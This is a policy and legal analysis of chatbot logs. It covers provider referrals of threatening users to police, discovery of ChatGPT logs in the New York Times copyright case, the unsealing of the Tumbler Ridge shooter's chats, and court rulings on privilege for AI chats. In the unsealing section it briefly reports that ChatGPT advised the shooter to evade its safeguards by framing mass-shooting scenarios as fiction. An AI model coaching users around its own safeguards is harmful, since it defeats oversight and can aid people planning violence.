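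Court records list a charge under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the charge is a second-degree felony. The court appointed a public defender and set the user's arraignment for November 2. Downing (2026) counts at least three such conversations that had reached the police since August, in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

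These reports don't show whether Anthropic prevented an attack. The woman may have been planning one, or she may have written something ugly in a place she thought was private. Either way no attack took place, so a referral that saved lives and one that achieved nothing can look the same afterwards. But a missed attack makes headlines, so a provider that adjusts its criteria in response to bad publicity will tend to report too many people.

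*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* shows the stakes of reporting users to the police through three cases: the shootings in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University, and an incident in Strasbourg that led to an armed police response. Even a report that never leads to a charge can be dangerous, because officers may arrive expecting violence. Christakis objects that companies make these decisions largely in private and disclose almost nothing about their criteria, how many users they report or how often they are wrong. Without those figures, a few well-known cases can't show whether providers more often report harmless users or fail to report dangerous ones.

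### Five stages and eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues propose a way to judge referrals that doesn't depend on knowing how each case turned out. They divide the path from chat to courtroom into five stages. In the Florida case, these were:

1. Conversation: the woman wrote to Claude, which used her words to answer her.
2. Detection: Anthropic's software examined the same words for danger.
3. Review: a person read them to decide whether to report her.
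4. Referral: the police received information about the threat. At this stage a provider may also hand over account details.
5. Later use: the words could become evidence against her in a criminal case.

Each stage needs its own justification, so someone could consistently believe that Anthropic was right to alert the sheriff and that Florida is wrong to prosecute the woman for what she typed.

The researchers then set eight criteria, which they compare mainly with three sets of US rules: the emergency exception, the health-privacy law HIPAA, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Each criterion is required, presumptive, or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. One that fails a presumptive criterion needs a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. A recommended criterion gives the user more protection, but a referral can be justified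 without it.

| Criterion | What it demands | Strength | What the six companies disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such harm |
| Imminence | Harm that is about to occur | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent harm |
| Identifiable target | A person, place or group evidently at risk | Presumptive | No company requires one |
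| Basis of judgment | Facts in the chat, human review and published deciding factors | Required | Only OpenAI states that people decide; no company publishes the deciding factors |
| Recipient | Police for risks to others, but not for self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
| Minimisation | Stated types of information, and no more than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit on the amount |
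| Later use | Separate control over punishing the user for the chat itself | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice | Published criteria and procedure; telling the user once the risk has passed | Required in advance; recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI publishes both criteria and procedure; no company promises notice afterwards |

The strengths mostly follow the existing rules. For example, all three rules require serious harm, while only California's requires an identifiable victim. Imminence is an exception, because all three require it in some form but Cheon and colleagues make it only presumptive. They reason that a strict test would miss someone who had bought a weapon for an attack but not yet chosen a date. This is sensible, but it means the grading reflects the researchers' moral judgment as well as the law.

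They propose that a judge should have to approve any use of a referred chat to punish the user for the chat itself. They model this on a US rule that protects the records of patients in addiction treatment. Prosecutors could still use the chat as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way. The proposal matters because some threat laws assume that another person received or could have seen the threat, and it's unclear whether text typed only to a chatbot meets that condition.

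### What companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues filled in the table's last column by reading 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in October 2026. Three evaluators, all study authors, judged each company on eight points. They agreed unanimously on 40 of the 48 judgments. They then settled how to read conflicting documents and redid seven judgments, which brought the unanimous total to 41. The majority decided the rest.

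The most important finding is that no company discloses which facts it uses to decide whether to refer a user to the police. Users can't find out whether buying a gun, naming a victim or setting a date would lead a company to report them. No company promises to tell users after it has reported them, either. Google and Meta notify users, after a delay, when the police have made an emergency request, so they could presumably do the same after their own referrals.

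OpenAI ranks best, but that depends on whether its April notice or its later privacy policy prevails, and OpenAI doesn't say which does. The notice limits referrals to planned violence, while the policy lets OpenAI share data with governments for purposes that include protecting rights and property. All three evaluators at first gave weight to the policy, then adopted a rule that favours the more specific notice. If the policy prevails, none of the six companies limits referrals to physical danger. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property as well as people, and Microsoft may report crimes against the company itself.

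The evaluators shared the same instructions, so their agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right. Written policies also don't fully describe what companies do. Anthropic's documents don't promise that a person will review a case before a referral, but according to the Florida arrest report, a human team reviewed that case first.

### Applying the criteria to an ambiguous chat

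Maria's remark that she could strangle her manager is an easy case. She mentions no preparation or timing, and the rest of the chat shows that she is venting, so the criteria rule out a referral.

A harder hypothetical case involves Daniel, a driver Maria's firm has dismissed. Late one night he tells a chatbot that the manager has ruined his life and that everyone at the depot is going to remember him. He adds that he picked up a shotgun on Saturday. Three weeks earlier he had asked about the duck-hunting season, and in another chat about custody of his daughter.

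The harm would be severe if Daniel meant to shoot people, and the manager and the depot are identifiable targets. But he gives no date, so a referral would need the narrow exception, which requires a reviewer to confirm from the context that he intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. The shotgun gives him the means, but he may have it for hunting, given the hunting question. "Remember him" could refer to a massacre, but it could also refer to a lawsuit or a social-media post.

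On that evidence the provider shouldn't report Daniel yet. It could restrict his account, have the chatbot suggest counselling and watch for further messages. If he asked the next night what time the manager's shift ends, the innocent explanation would look much weaker and reporting him would be justified. The provider should then send the police the threatening passages and whatever they need to find him, but leave out the custody chat. It should tell him about the report once the danger has passed.

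This approach fails if Daniel attacks without writing again. Under OpenAI's more flexible criteria, a reviewer might report him on the first night, and it would be hard to call that unreasonable. The Florida messages fit the exception better than his, because the woman allegedly stated her intention outright before mentioning the gun. Minimisation is also difficult during review. The hunting question counts in Daniel's favour, but the reviewer has to look through his other chats to find it and may learn about the custody dispute.

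### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced a similar decision for decades. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues cite the scholar Lior's proposal that AI companies could owe a narrow duty of this kind, which courts would apply case by case.

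Providers can be compared to therapists because people tell both therapists and chatbots about thoughts they would hide from others. A provider has one advantage over a therapist, since it may hold the user's exact words over many months. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas a reviewer has to guess from a stranger's transcript. A therapist can also warn the person in danger, which a provider may be unable to do if it knows that person only as "my manager".

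A therapist learns about a threat when the patient mentions it, but what a provider learns depends on how much it scans. If the duty applied only to threats the provider knew about, it could reduce its legal risk by scanning less. If the duty also applied to threats it should have found, the safest course would be to scan everything and report anything doubtful.

The most important difference is that therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality, to which *Tarasoff* created an exception, while chatbot providers have no such duty. Imposing only the duty to warn on providers would expose users to disclosure without giving them the confidentiality that therapy patients have. The duty also might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. California's current rules refer to a serious threat that the patient has communicated against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the scenarios that OpenAI's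 staff read may not have named anyone.

### Mandatory reporting or discretion

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, under the existing US duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material. A duty to report threats would be harder to apply because the same violent sentence can come from a killer, a novelist or an exhausted employee, whereas an abuse image is illegal whatever the user meant by it. Even the existing system has trouble with volume. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police.

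The argument for a duty to report is that companies now set their own thresholds, and their executives can overrule the staff who have read the chats. Eby wants a consistent national threshold for reporting people who plot or threaten violence. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, agrees that Canada should consider a reporting rule. But she warns in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". The earlier arithmetic supports her warning, since about eleven in twelve flagged chats were innocent even after a second filter.

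Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill would require companies to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police when users pose a risk to others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). It wouldn't require them to notify the police in any particular case. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained about this omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) is still pressing for "clear, enforceable expectations" on reporting credible threats.

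Companies might report more people even without an explicit duty to do so. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, and notes that later regulations will settle many of the details. An Epoch Times article on the bill argues that vague obligations and large fines would push companies to monitor users more closely and send more chats to the police. That concern is reasonable, because a company faces little obvious penalty under the bill for reporting an innocent person but could face both a regulator and a lawsuit for missing an attacker.

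The bill is not yet law. In early December it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects changes. Even after it passes, the government would have to set up a new commission and consult on regulations. OpenAI faces lawsuits for not alerting the police, though JURIST considers it unclear whether the company was legally required to. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company also lost a bid to keep the shooter's chats secret.

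If legislators create a duty to report, it should probably apply only after a trained reviewer has read a chat and concluded that a serious attack is likely. This rule would require no new scanning. It might well have covered the Tumbler Ridge case, given what OpenAI's employees reportedly concluded. A company could evade it by discouraging reviewers from recording their conclusions, so a regulator would need to check a sample of closed cases.

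Publishing the criteria, as C-34 would require, is a more modest step and should come first. Companies should also have to publish how many users they report and how often the police find no real danger. Without those numbers, legislators would be choosing a threshold with little idea of how many innocent people it would affect.

### Police or crisis services for self-harm

A user who is thinking about suicide needs a different response. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and Cheon and colleagues found no later change. The other five companies' documents do not rule out such referrals.

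There are good reasons to keep the police out of most of these cases. Suicide is not a crime in most countries, and Cheon and colleagues cite research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive treatment. They also cite researchers who warn that automated detection of suicide risk can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospital stays. A chatbot can instead offer a local helpline and encourage the user to contact a friend or a doctor. C-34 would require crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to Global News.

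OpenAI also lets adults name a trusted contact. If its software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour, and any notification leaves out the chat itself. Meta alerts parents when teenagers show signs of distress, even if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous. A mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit, though perhaps not when the parent is causing the teenager's distress.

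None of these measures is enough when a user has already taken an overdose and won't call anyone. A helpline can't send help to somebody it can't locate, and a trusted contact may be asleep. The provider should then contact an ambulance service, or the police if only they can reach the person in time. HIPAA allows such disclosures in health care, and Cheon and colleagues recommend, but don't require, keeping the police out of self-harm cases.

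Some users threaten both themselves and others, for example by writing that they will kill their family and then themselves. Cheon and colleagues would assess the two dangers separately, sending the police only information about the threat to the family and directing the user to crisis support. This may not work in practice, because officers going to the home need to know that the user is suicidal.

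## Preserving and handing over users' logs in a lawsuit

A civil lawsuit can expose far more conversations than police demands usually do. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to government requests. In one set of copyright cases, a judge has ordered the company to hand over 108 million chats, almost all from people with no connection to the dispute.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in Manhattan has since combined its case with others brought by news organisations and authors. Lee (2026) counts 16 lawsuits in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it. OpenAI relies on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for things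 unrelated to the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her orders.

### The order to stop deleting chats

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chats that might contain evidence. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, and by May it still had not told her whether it would.

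Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This legal hold applied even if a user had pressed delete or a privacy law required erasure. The next day, OpenAI (2025) sent a letter asking her to reconsider, objecting that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that it already kept tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add little.

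Three days after the first order, Wang answered in a further *Order* (2025) with the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such people delete more than others do, the surviving chats will understate how common copying was. Stein upheld the hold on June 26, calling this a "permissible inference" about some users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

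The publishers claim that OpenAI deleted about a third of chats, as Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. If the deleted chats reproduced articles three times as often as the rest, a study of the surviving chats would understate the true rate by 40%. A larger sample of surviving chats would not correct the error.

But nobody had shown that the deleted chats differed from the ones users kept, and the judges could have tested this less intrusively. Wang invited the parties to propose limits on the hold, or a way to compare the two groups. OpenAI could have kept a random sample of deleted chats for that comparison. The sample would have had to be large, because reproductions are rare, but most deletions would still have taken effect.

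Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang told the parties in late May that the hold was "not forever". By October 2025 the court had stopped requiring OpenAI to keep newly deleted chats, but Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) reports that those already set aside were still being kept. If Maria deleted her conversation about epilepsy in June 2025, a copy may therefore still have existed after the hold ended.

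### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

The publishers had asked in May 2024 for chats related to their content. OpenAI compresses older chats for storage, leaving only a few details, such as the date, searchable. Finding every mention of The New York Times would have meant decompressing billions of conversations, so the two sides agreed to use a sample.

The publishers and OpenAI bargained for months over the size of the sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion chats in May 2025 and asked the court for 120 million in July. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. The sample was drawn at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It excluded business, education and API customers, so it could include Maria's personal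 chats but none from her employer's account.

In October the publishers wanted the whole sample, but OpenAI offered to search it itself and hand over only the matching chats. The search would use keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in a plaintiff's article. For the other chats, OpenAI would supply only the results of classifiers that sort conversations by topic.

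OpenAI (2025) based its argument for this plan on the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would be relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. Under OpenAI's plan, the publishers' lawyers would never have opened the remaining 19,998,800 or more.

Wang's *Order* of November 7 required OpenAI to hand over the whole sample once it had removed users' identities. In early December she refused to reconsider and told OpenAI to give the same chats to the authors. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, and OpenAI complied.

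### Why the judges allowed it

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case through discovery. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the likely benefit of the evidence against the burden of producing it, considering factors such as how much is at stake and which side has access to the information.

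Wang found the whole sample relevant. Chats that reproduce articles could support the publishers' claims, and the rest could bear on OpenAI's defence. If OpenAI wants to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT to write code or plan meals, the publishers can ask to see what people do with it. This reasoning has no obvious limit, because any provider that defends itself by describing typical use makes every typical chat relevant. Courts therefore have to rely almost entirely on proportionality to protect users.

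On that test, Wang called the users' privacy interests sincere but found the burden small. She relied on three safeguards:

- Sampling had reduced the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million.
- OpenAI had removed names and other identifiers.
- A protective order, which limits who may see records and what they may do with them, already covered evidence in the case.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) explains that only the Times's lawyers and expert analysts could see the chats, and they could not use them commercially or disclose them without permission. The publishers said their lawyers and experts had followed these rules for two years without giving OpenAI cause for concern.

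A district judge overturns this kind of order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Stein held that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports, but he did not have to decide whether he would have made the same choice. His ruling is therefore weaker support for handing over whole samples than the headlines suggested.

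### The users who were not in court

OpenAI's best argument was that the chats belonged to people who were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. Users could not tell whether the sample included any of their chats.

OpenAI cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court blocked the handover of thousands of wiretapped conversations because a judge had not first limited them to relevant ones. A protective order was not enough, since it could not prevent the initial disclosure to the other side. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein distinguished the case because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal. ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them.

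The point about voluntary disclosure looks less persuasive since June 2026, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Chatrie*. That case concerned a police search and does not control civil discovery. Still, Maria's choice to send her words to a chatbot is very different from choosing to show them to a newspaper's lawyers.

OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had resisted handing over its own staff's chats. When OpenAI asked for 82,150 logs from the newspaper's internal tool, the Times objected that the request was disproportionate and cited reporters' need to protect their sources. Wang refused to order the newspaper to produce the logs. Reporters' sources have special legal protection in some circumstances, so the two sets of chats are not equivalent. But the Times had lawyers to argue for its reporters, while the ChatGPT users had to rely on OpenAI, which had its own reasons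 for keeping the logs from the publishers.

A court could reduce this problem by appointing a lawyer to speak for the users. That lawyer could have asked, for instance, why the experts needed to read any chat about a medical diagnosis.

### Was OpenAI's search a good alternative?

The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their work product, meaning their preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI replied that both sides had already exchanged search terms for other evidence in the case. A better objection to the plan is that if OpenAI ran the search, the publishers could not easily check what it had missed or test a different idea about how ChatGPT uses their articles.

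Both sides overstated their case on relevance. In November the publishers claimed that 14% to 24% of chats were relevant, because a study had classified that share as seeking information. OpenAI (2025) replied that this category would include a question about how to poach an egg. It also compared the order to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The comparison conveys the scale of the intrusion but omits that OpenAI was using general patterns of chatbot use as a defence.

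Wang had relied on a music publishers' case against Anthropic in which the court ordered the company to hand over a whole sample of five million records. OpenAI countered that Anthropic had offered the whole sample, so the judge in that case never had to decide whether to filter it first. That seems a fair criticism of the precedent, though Wang later gave other reasons for her order.

Stein held that Wang had no duty to choose the least burdensome form of discovery or to explain why she rejected OpenAI's proposal. That may be legally correct, but Stein did not answer the most useful question, which is whether the publishers could have tested the whole sample without being able to read all of it.

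OpenAI could probably have kept the de-identified chats on a secure machine and let the publishers' experts run their own searches without showing OpenAI the terms. The machine would have shown them only the matching chats. If the experts suspected that a search for 30 matching words was too strict, they could have tried 16. They might also have read a small random sample to check the topic classifiers. This would have protected the publishers' strategy and most users' privacy.

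OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls the company arranged to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. These controls make a leak less likely, but an analyst could still read about Maria's seizures on a screen.

### What a bigger sample buys

A large sample has a statistical justification. Suppose one chat in 100,000 reproduces an article, the low end of the publishers' estimate. A sample of *n* chats would then contain about *n* ÷ 100,000 reproductions. The actual count would vary by chance, and for an event this rare, the relative 95% margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the expected count.

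For 20 million chats, the expected count is 200 reproductions. The square root of 200 is about 14.1, and the margin is twice that, or roughly 28 reproductions (14%) either way.

| Sample | Expected reproductions at the assumed rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 62% |
| 20 million | 200 | 14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 2% |

With one million chats, the publishers could barely distinguish four reproductions from sixteen. Twenty million would give a useful estimate. Halving the margin of error always takes four times as many chats. Increasing the sample from 20 million to 120 million would cut the margin from 14% to 6% but expose another 100 million chats, and it is hard to see how the added precision would change the outcome of a fair-use dispute.

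These figures justify counting matches across 20 million chats, but they don't show that anyone needs to read them all, because software can do the counting.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one chat in 830,000, well below the assumed rate, with a margin of error of roughly 40%. If the true rate is that low, a sample of one million chats would have had about a 30% chance of containing no reproductions, so the sample size did matter.

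The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as a reproduction and how the chats were chosen. Microsoft handed over 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot, selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that an expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of them, about one in 138, shared at least 16 words with news content used to inform Copilot's answers. Only 24 Copilot responses matched 30 or more words of an author's book. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users get copied text, because the sample was targeted.

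### What de-identification leaves in

A de-identified log can still be very private. OpenAI's process removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but its witnesses said in two sworn statements that it was not designed to remove medical details, finances, source code or trading strategies. Maria's diagnosis would therefore stay in her chat even if her name was removed.

When OpenAI realised it might have to produce everything, it told Wang that it would try to strengthen the process. It now says the process is intended to remove or mask identifiers and "other private information". OpenAI hasn't published an error rate, so it's unclear how much sensitive text remained. But aggressive masking could delete names and dates that an expert needs to recognise a news article.

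The best-known evidence that people can be identified from such text comes from America Online (AOL), which released search queries from 650,000 users in August 2006 after removing their names. As OpenAI (2025) reminded the court, two Times reporters identified one user from her queries alone. OpenAI also cited the law professor Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), which argues that anonymisation often fails because separate harmless details can identify a person when combined.

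The AOL example shows that re-identification is possible, but it probably overstates the risk to a typical user in the OpenAI sample. The reporters could read many AOL queries from the same person together. OpenAI's sample was a tiny share of its stored chats. If it was drawn from 20 billion, it included one chat in a thousand, and somebody with 1,000 chats would on average have one in the sample. A reader would have fewer details to combine, although one long conversation like Maria's could contain enough to identify the user.

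AOL also published its data for anyone to examine, while the publishers' experts work under a protective order. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer and former attorney in the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, told Bloomberg Law that re-identification is a real worry in general but that he could not imagine these lawyers trying it. They have little to gain from learning who Maria is and could face court sanctions for misusing her chat.

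Sanctions would not deter a thief, and each extra group with access gives a thief another way to get the logs. The risk also grows if a reader already knows part of the story, as Maria's manager does. De-identification therefore works best with tight limits on access, and it would be a poor reason to release such chats to the public.

### The order for 88 million more

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. The logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to block the reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order was short, and Wang said she would give fuller reasons later. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the chats as recently discovered and anonymous. The parties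 were to discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference.

The filter gives the publishers a legitimate reason to want older chats. If the filter works, ChatGPT copied text less often after OpenAI added it, and an average across both periods could hide a much higher rate at the start. But a random sample of the older chats might have been enough. At the assumed rate, 20 million of them would give the same 14% margin as the first sample, and the 88 million would reduce it only to about 7%.

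In July 2026, The New York Times (2026) and other news plaintiffs also asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the first sample, alleging that the company had broken court orders and failed to preserve logs. They wanted the court to find that the logs contained, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying of their work.

OpenAI cites the 24 reproductions as evidence that copying is rare, and says the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. A word-matching search could presumably have found those 24 chats without giving the publishers the rest. But OpenAI's use of the total also shows why the publishers wanted to check the sample themselves. As of November 2, Stein had not ruled on either side's request for judgment without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

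### Publishing the Tumbler Ridge chats

Handing over a log in discovery does not make it public. Public access usually becomes an issue when a party files the log with the court, because Americans have a general right to inspect court records. Anyone who wants to keep the filing sealed has to justify the secrecy, and a protective order agreed for discovery may not be enough.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and the British Columbia government sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI wanted the shooter's chats sealed in the lawsuits. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California ordered their release on December 3, 2026. She found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's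 interest in access. She held that a blanket seal was especially inappropriate because the press had already revealed many of the chats.

Corley rejected three arguments for secrecy:

- **British Columbia's privacy law.** OpenAI had referred to it only vaguely, and no person or organisation in the province had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more that the request had been pending.
- **The police investigation.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for the chats to be sealed, and the provincial government opposed sealing them.
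- **The Stored Communications Act.** OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This leaves room for a better-supported argument in another case, but it is a setback for the view that the Act protects chatbot users.

Corley allowed narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested, covering tactical advice and operational guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to propose how to file those passages under seal. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the plaintiffs' case depends partly on how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems and allegedly asked for violent sexual fantasies. She set December 8 for the release of everything else.

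The case for publication is strong here. Legislators are deciding whether to make companies report threats, and the chats will let people judge OpenAI's decision not to call the police. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in hiding embarrassing answers. But the redactions may be too narrow. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction. Such advice could help an imitator even if it doesn't explain how to make a weapon.

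Corley's reliance on the absence of objections is less convincing, because people may not know that they appear in somebody else's chats. Suppose Daniel, the dismissed driver in the earlier example, had attacked the depot, and the victims' families had sued the chatbot's provider. His logs would include the conversation about custody of his daughter. The daughter's mother could hardly object to its release if she didn't know it existed. Before unsealing logs like these, a court could have someone independent look for private details about other people and redact any that don't matter to the case.

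## Deciding whether a person's own chats are protected from disclosure

Lawyers who want one person's chats usually don't need to get them from the provider. Suppose Maria sues the logistics firm for keeping her on night shifts after her diagnosis. The firm's lawyers can ask her directly for every chat about her epilepsy, her shifts and the lawsuit. She may be able to withhold some of them, but US judges mostly began deciding which ones in 2026, and they disagree.

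### The order of the questions

1. Does Maria control the chats? She has to produce only records in her "possession, custody, or control". Those include her personal ChatGPT account, which she can open herself. The firm already controls her work account.
2. Are the chats relevant and proportional to the needs of the case? Her first description of her seizures probably is. A chat about her holiday isn't.
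3. Does attorney-client privilege apply? It covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice.
4. Does work-product protection apply? It covers material that someone prepared for a lawsuit they were fighting or expected. A judge can override it if the opponent has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable substitute.
5. Has she waived the protection? Telling an outsider generally ends attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection usually survives unless she tells her opponent or makes it much likelier that the opponent will find out.

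The firm has to show that the chats are relevant, and Maria then has to show that a protection applies. She would normally list the chats she is withholding, and the judge might read them privately before ruling.

The chat in which Maria asked about night shifts and drafted a letter to personnel would probably fail the third and fourth questions. She had no lawyer and wanted a different shift, not a lawsuit. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* reaches the same view on privilege for an employee who uses ChatGPT to complain to personnel about discrimination. If Maria later used ChatGPT to prepare her court papers, she would have a much better claim to work-product protection for those chats.

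### Heppner's notes for his lawyers

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defences. FBI agents searching his home seized devices containing about 31 of these documents. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge decided whether they were privileged.

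In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors. He found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all of them:

- Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim.
- The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
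- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could, it told them to consult a qualified attorney.

Rakoff thought the last point was a closer question than the others, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. If they had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant helping a lawyer sometimes does. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. Rakoff also held that Heppner had waived any privilege in the information from his lawyers that he typed into Claude.

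The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither asked for the documents nor shaped them. In Rakoff's view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner was convicted of securities fraud, wire fraud and other offences in May.

### Two plaintiffs without lawyers

On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a judge in Michigan protected another user's chats. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment lawsuit, and the defendants wanted everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused their request, first because they had filed it 18 days after the discovery deadline. He also found that the material was irrelevant or at best disproportionate, and that work-product protection covered it. Warner had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, he reasoned, because chatbots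 are "tools, not persons", and she had not given anything to her opponents.

*Warner* is weaker authority on chatbots than its reputation suggests because Patti had several independent reasons for the ruling. In the same order, Patti also made Warner sign releases for her records from two therapists and a doctor. Maria could likewise protect her chats from disclosure and still have to let the firm's lawyers see her neurologist's notes.

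The fullest answer to Rakoff came on March 30 in a Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer, was suing V2X for race discrimination. V2X wanted to know which AI tool he was using, in case he had given it the company's confidential documents. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that work-product protection covered his use of AI. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative", and its drafters changed it in 1970 to cover more than lawyers' work.

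Dominguez Braswell also rejected the idea that a provider's access to chats ends all privacy in them. She reasoned that Gmail users have not given up all confidentiality even though Google can access the emails it stores. She thought the case for privacy might be stronger with chatbots, because companies design them to invite personal disclosures.

Dominguez Braswell still ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents, since the name alone would not reveal his strategy. She also allowed both sides to put such documents only into AI services whose contracts barred training on them, limited disclosure and guaranteed deletion on request. She acknowledged that this restriction ruled out most free and cheap chatbots, and that people without lawyers could rarely afford the alternatives.

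### Which conflicts are real

| Case | Who used the chatbot | Lawyer's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal criminal case | The defendant | Represented him but did not direct the use | No protection |
| *Warner*, federal civil case | The plaintiff | None | Work product |
| *Morgan*, federal civil case | The plaintiff | None | Work product, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate*, Texas business case | An executive of the plaintiff company | Represented the company | Most chats were work product |
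| *Assini*, New York business case | A defendant | None | Judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI |
| Massachusetts civil case | The plaintiff's romantic partner | Represented the plaintiff but had no part in the use | No work-product protection |

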